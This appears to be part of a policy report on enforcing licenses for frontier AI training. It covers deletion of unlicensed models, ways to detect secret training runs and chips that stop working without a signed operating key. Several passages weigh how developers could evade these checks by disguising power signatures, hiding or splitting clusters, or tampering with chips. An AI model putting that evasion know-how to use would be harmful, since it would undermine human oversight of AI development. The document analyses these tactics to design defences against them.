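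Destroying a model trained without a license wastes the electricity and chip time used to train it, and perhaps a useful product. The main argument for deletion is deterrence. If a developer can always get a license later, it has little reason to wait for one. If a review takes 120 days, a developer that trains without waiting gains about four months on competitors that wait.

A late license should therefore remove that advantage. The authority could review the model as if it were new, ignore the money already spent on it, and keep it out of service for twice the time the developer had saved, or 240 days in this example. During that time, the developer could run the model only for approved tests. This rule would not apply to a late filer if the lapse had saved it no time.

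A developer should normally have to delete a model if it deliberately trained the model without permission or defied a suspension, or if the model fails its review. Deletion should also be required if the training records are missing, because the authority could not then tell whether someone had tampered with the model. The deletion order should cover copies and any models trained largely on the deleted model's outputs, as an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act does. Investigators should keep one sealed copy until the case is over, and customers who adapted the model in good faith should get time to move their work elsewhere before the developer deletes their versions.

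## Detecting unlicensed training and licenses built into chips

Unlicensed training is harder to detect than unlicensed sales, because a training run takes place inside a data center that may belong to someone else or be in another country.

### Reports from developers and cloud companies

The easiest way for a regulator to get information about training is from developers. While Executive Order 14110 was in force, from October 2023 to January 2025, the Commerce Department required developers of the largest models to report on their training, security and test results. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* attributes this requirement to section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which the department had mostly used for one-off surveys of defense industries. A licensing statute should create its own reporting duty.

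A developer that trains in secret won't report it, and one that reports its training may understate the computation used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips. It finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking developers' figures.

Cloud companies can provide a partial check, because they already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long. At the speeds assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours (100,000 chips for 29 days). A statute could make providers report any customer that passes 7 million chip-hours. The authority would have to add up each customer's totals, since a customer can rent from several providers. Software can also recognize AI training from a cluster's power and network use, with 95 percent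 accuracy in tests that Ansari cites. But nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Cloud records miss developers that own their data centers.

### Sales records and satellite images

To find a privately owned cluster, the authority can start with the sales records of the few companies that make nearly all advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million such chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That is enough for ten clusters of 100,000, although the chips may be spread among many buyers. Even a complete list of owners wouldn't show where the chips are or what they are being used for.

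Satellite images can reveal a large data center by its cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the time each site would need to reach the usual threshold on its own.

| Chips at one site | Power | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Visible cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 290 days | Cooling plant unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
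| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-meter container |

An automated classifier found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site small enough to escape detection would therefore need years to reach today's threshold on its own. But if better algorithms led Congress to lower the threshold to 10^24 operations, a thousand chips could reach it in 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a determined developer might hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

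### Power meters, inspections and whistleblowers

Utility records can reveal a site that draws 10 MW around the clock, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines stand out in the same way. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for a more specific sign. During training, chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular pattern that running models for customers doesn't produce.

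The method recognized at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings at a facility's power supply, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. At that rate, a single site would produce about three false alarms a day, so it is better to judge a whole day's readings together. This still caught at least 87 percent of runs under the most effective disguise tested, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale training, that disguise also increased the computation needed by 93 to 267 percent. However, the power readings were simulated, and other equipment with a similar cycle can trigger the alarm, so an alarm should lead to an inspection rather than a fine.

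*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, would use inspectors to confirm or dismiss suspicions that other methods raise. Inspectors can count chips and read logs, but they can't watch every site all the time. They should arrive with little notice, or the developer could move equipment first.

Employees may be the only people who know what a training run is for. In May 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An AI statute could offer the same share for reporting unlicensed training, but the reward would depend on the size of the fine. If a violation lasted 100 days, a fine of $1 million a day would earn the employee who reported it $10 million to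 $30 million. At the FRONTIER Act's $10,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement, the reward for the same period would be at most $300,000, which may not make up for a lost career.

### Split runs and later training

Developers can also divide a run among several sites, each too small to attract attention. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that this would take about $3.8 billion of hardware at 10^26 operations, but far less at lower thresholds. Purchases on that scale leave traces, so Rahman recommends tracking chips, examining company accounts and protecting whistleblowers. Registration rules for clusters should cover memory as well as speed.

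A model can become more capable after the training run that the authority reviewed. Ansari notes that developers can train it further, transfer abilities from a larger model, or let it use more computation when it answers questions. A statute could count all the training behind a model toward one total, including the training of any model it learned from. That total wouldn't include extra computation during use, so the authority would still need to test capabilities.

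### Developers abroad

A US authority has little direct power over a company that trains in another country, but it can restrict what the company gets from the United States. A deployment license could apply to anyone who offers a model to American users, wherever it was trained, and the law could bar American cloud companies from renting chips to unlicensed developers. An existing export rule requires Americans to get a license before they support foreign weapons programs or some Chinese chip production, and *Existing Authorities* notes that the rule defines support broadly. Congress could extend the rule to cover support for unlicensed training. Export rules generally exempt published software, so they would do little to restrict a foreign model that anyone can download.

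Control over chips gives the government more leverage. In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed. The committee version of one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would require export licenses for advanced chips and ban sales of the most powerful ones to countries of concern, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

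Another bill, the Chip Security Act, addresses smuggling. The March text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism that shows whether someone has diverted an exported chip. Location checks or periodic audits would qualify. In a location check, a server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server.

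The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. None of these measures would stop a foreign developer that uses chips made in its own country, so the United States would need an agreement with that country's government.

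### How a chip enforces a license

The committee version of the Chip Security Act does not require a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Some researchers want to go further and build chips that work only with a current digital license. They call this offline licensing, because the chip doesn't need an internet connection. The digital license is a small file that works as an operating key and is separate from the legal license. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) and O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how it would work:

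1. The authority creates a file that names one chip and states how much work it may do, for example as a number of clock cycles. It signs the file with a secret master key.
2. The chip's owner loads the file over a network or from a drive.
3. The chip checks the signature, using a public code in its memory that can verify signatures but not create them. It also checks that the file names this chip and that the owner hasn't used it before.
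4. A meter subtracts the chip's work from the allowance.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip looks for another valid operating key. If there is none, it stops or slows down. One design cuts its performance to 1 percent.

A month's operating keys for 100,000 chips would permit roughly one run at the usual threshold.

A more selective design could stop large training runs after a license lapses while letting the developer keep serving hospitals and other customers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing a second processor into a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, where it can inspect all data going in and out. This guarantee processor could require an operating key only for computations above a set size. Regulators could change the rules through software updates, and the processor could block the chip if the owner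 didn't install them at set intervals, such as every three months.

### Revocation by not renewing

With such chips, the authority can revoke permission by not issuing the next operating key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this as a pause button that governments could use after the hardware has been sold. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send a shutdown signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building, so the chip has to stop by default.

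How quickly this works depends on the keys. An owner with three unused 30-day keys could keep operating for three months. If the meter counts work instead of time, a key lasts twice as long on a chip running at half speed. Petrie's design resets the allowance to zero whenever the chip loses power, which makes the allowance harder to save up.

Because the chip stops by default, the developer has to sue to get a key. Normally, the authority would have to order a shutdown and defend the order. The meter will also stop the chip when its allowance runs out, even if a timely renewal application has kept the legal license in force. The statute should therefore require the authority to supply operating keys for as long as the license continues or a court has paused its loss.

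### A 30-day key during a court stay

Suppose a developer loads 30-day operating keys, metered by time, on May 20. The authority revokes the developer's license on June 1. The statute prohibits new training immediately but lets existing services run until July 1 while a court considers a stay. The court grants the stay on June 28.

| Date | What the law allows | What the chips do if the authority issues no more keys |
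|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Existing services, but no new training | Everything, including training |
| June 19 | Existing services | Nothing, because the keys have run out |
| June 28 | Existing services, until the appeal ends | Nothing |

The chips allow training for 18 days after it becomes unlawful, then shut down lawful services 12 days before the court's deadline. To avoid the first problem, the authority could give training chips separate keys that last only a day or two. To avoid the second, it should have to issue a 12-day key for the service chips on June 19. A full 30-day key would keep them running until July 19 even if the court refused the stay.

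Once the court grants the stay, the authority should issue 30-day keys from July 1 until the appeal ends, and deliver each a few days early in case of technical trouble. An independent key holder should be able to issue them on the court's order if the authority refuses.

### How close the technology is

Some of the parts needed to build licenses into chips already exist. Nvidia's H100 chip counts its operations and checks the signature on its built-in software at startup, and Intel has sold licenses that unlock features of its processors. But Ansari says hardware off-switches are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reports that most enforcement mechanisms are still policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build.

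Petrie calculates that even 10,000 separate off-switches would take up less than 1 percent of a chip like the H100, so space isn't the main obstacle, but time may be. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Changing the built-in software of existing chips would be faster but less secure.

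### Objections to licenses built into chips

Owners have physical possession of the chips, so they could try to defeat the controls. A hardware security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that researchers had broken every sealed security module they got hold of. Petrie proposes spreading thousands of independent off-switches across each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Ansari thinks it is enough if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear safeguards. That may work for a developer that admits inspectors, but not for smuggled chips.

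Anyone who stole the master key could authorize any chip, and if the authority lost every copy, all the chips that depend on it would eventually stop. Petrie suggests keeping backups in different places, using separate master keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each operating key.

Requiring several signatures protects better against theft than against abuse, because an abusive issuer can refuse to sign. If a license needs signatures from all five key holders, any one of them can shut down a developer by refusing. If it needs only three, a shutdown takes three refusals. If it needs two, a shutdown takes four refusals, but any two holders could approve a dangerous training run. A statute could therefore require two signatures to continue existing services and four to start a new training run.

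*Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that whoever holds the signing key is the real governing authority, so the statute should specify who the key holders are and how to remove them. In June 2026, the government needed Anthropic's cooperation to take two models offline, but with these chips it could have withheld the keys instead. Ansari expects many countries to reject hardware that a foreign government can disable. Petrie and colleagues concede that a global system would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest that several major states should have to approve its rules, or that the chips should only report their activity, not block it.

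Chips already sold are a more immediate problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that the share of uncontrolled chips will fall as new ones replace them, but slowly. The 20.2 million chips Epoch AI counted would be enough for about 200 clusters of 100,000. O'Gara and colleagues therefore see particular value in controls that can be added to existing chips. The authority would still need sales records, power meters and inspectors for chips without such controls.
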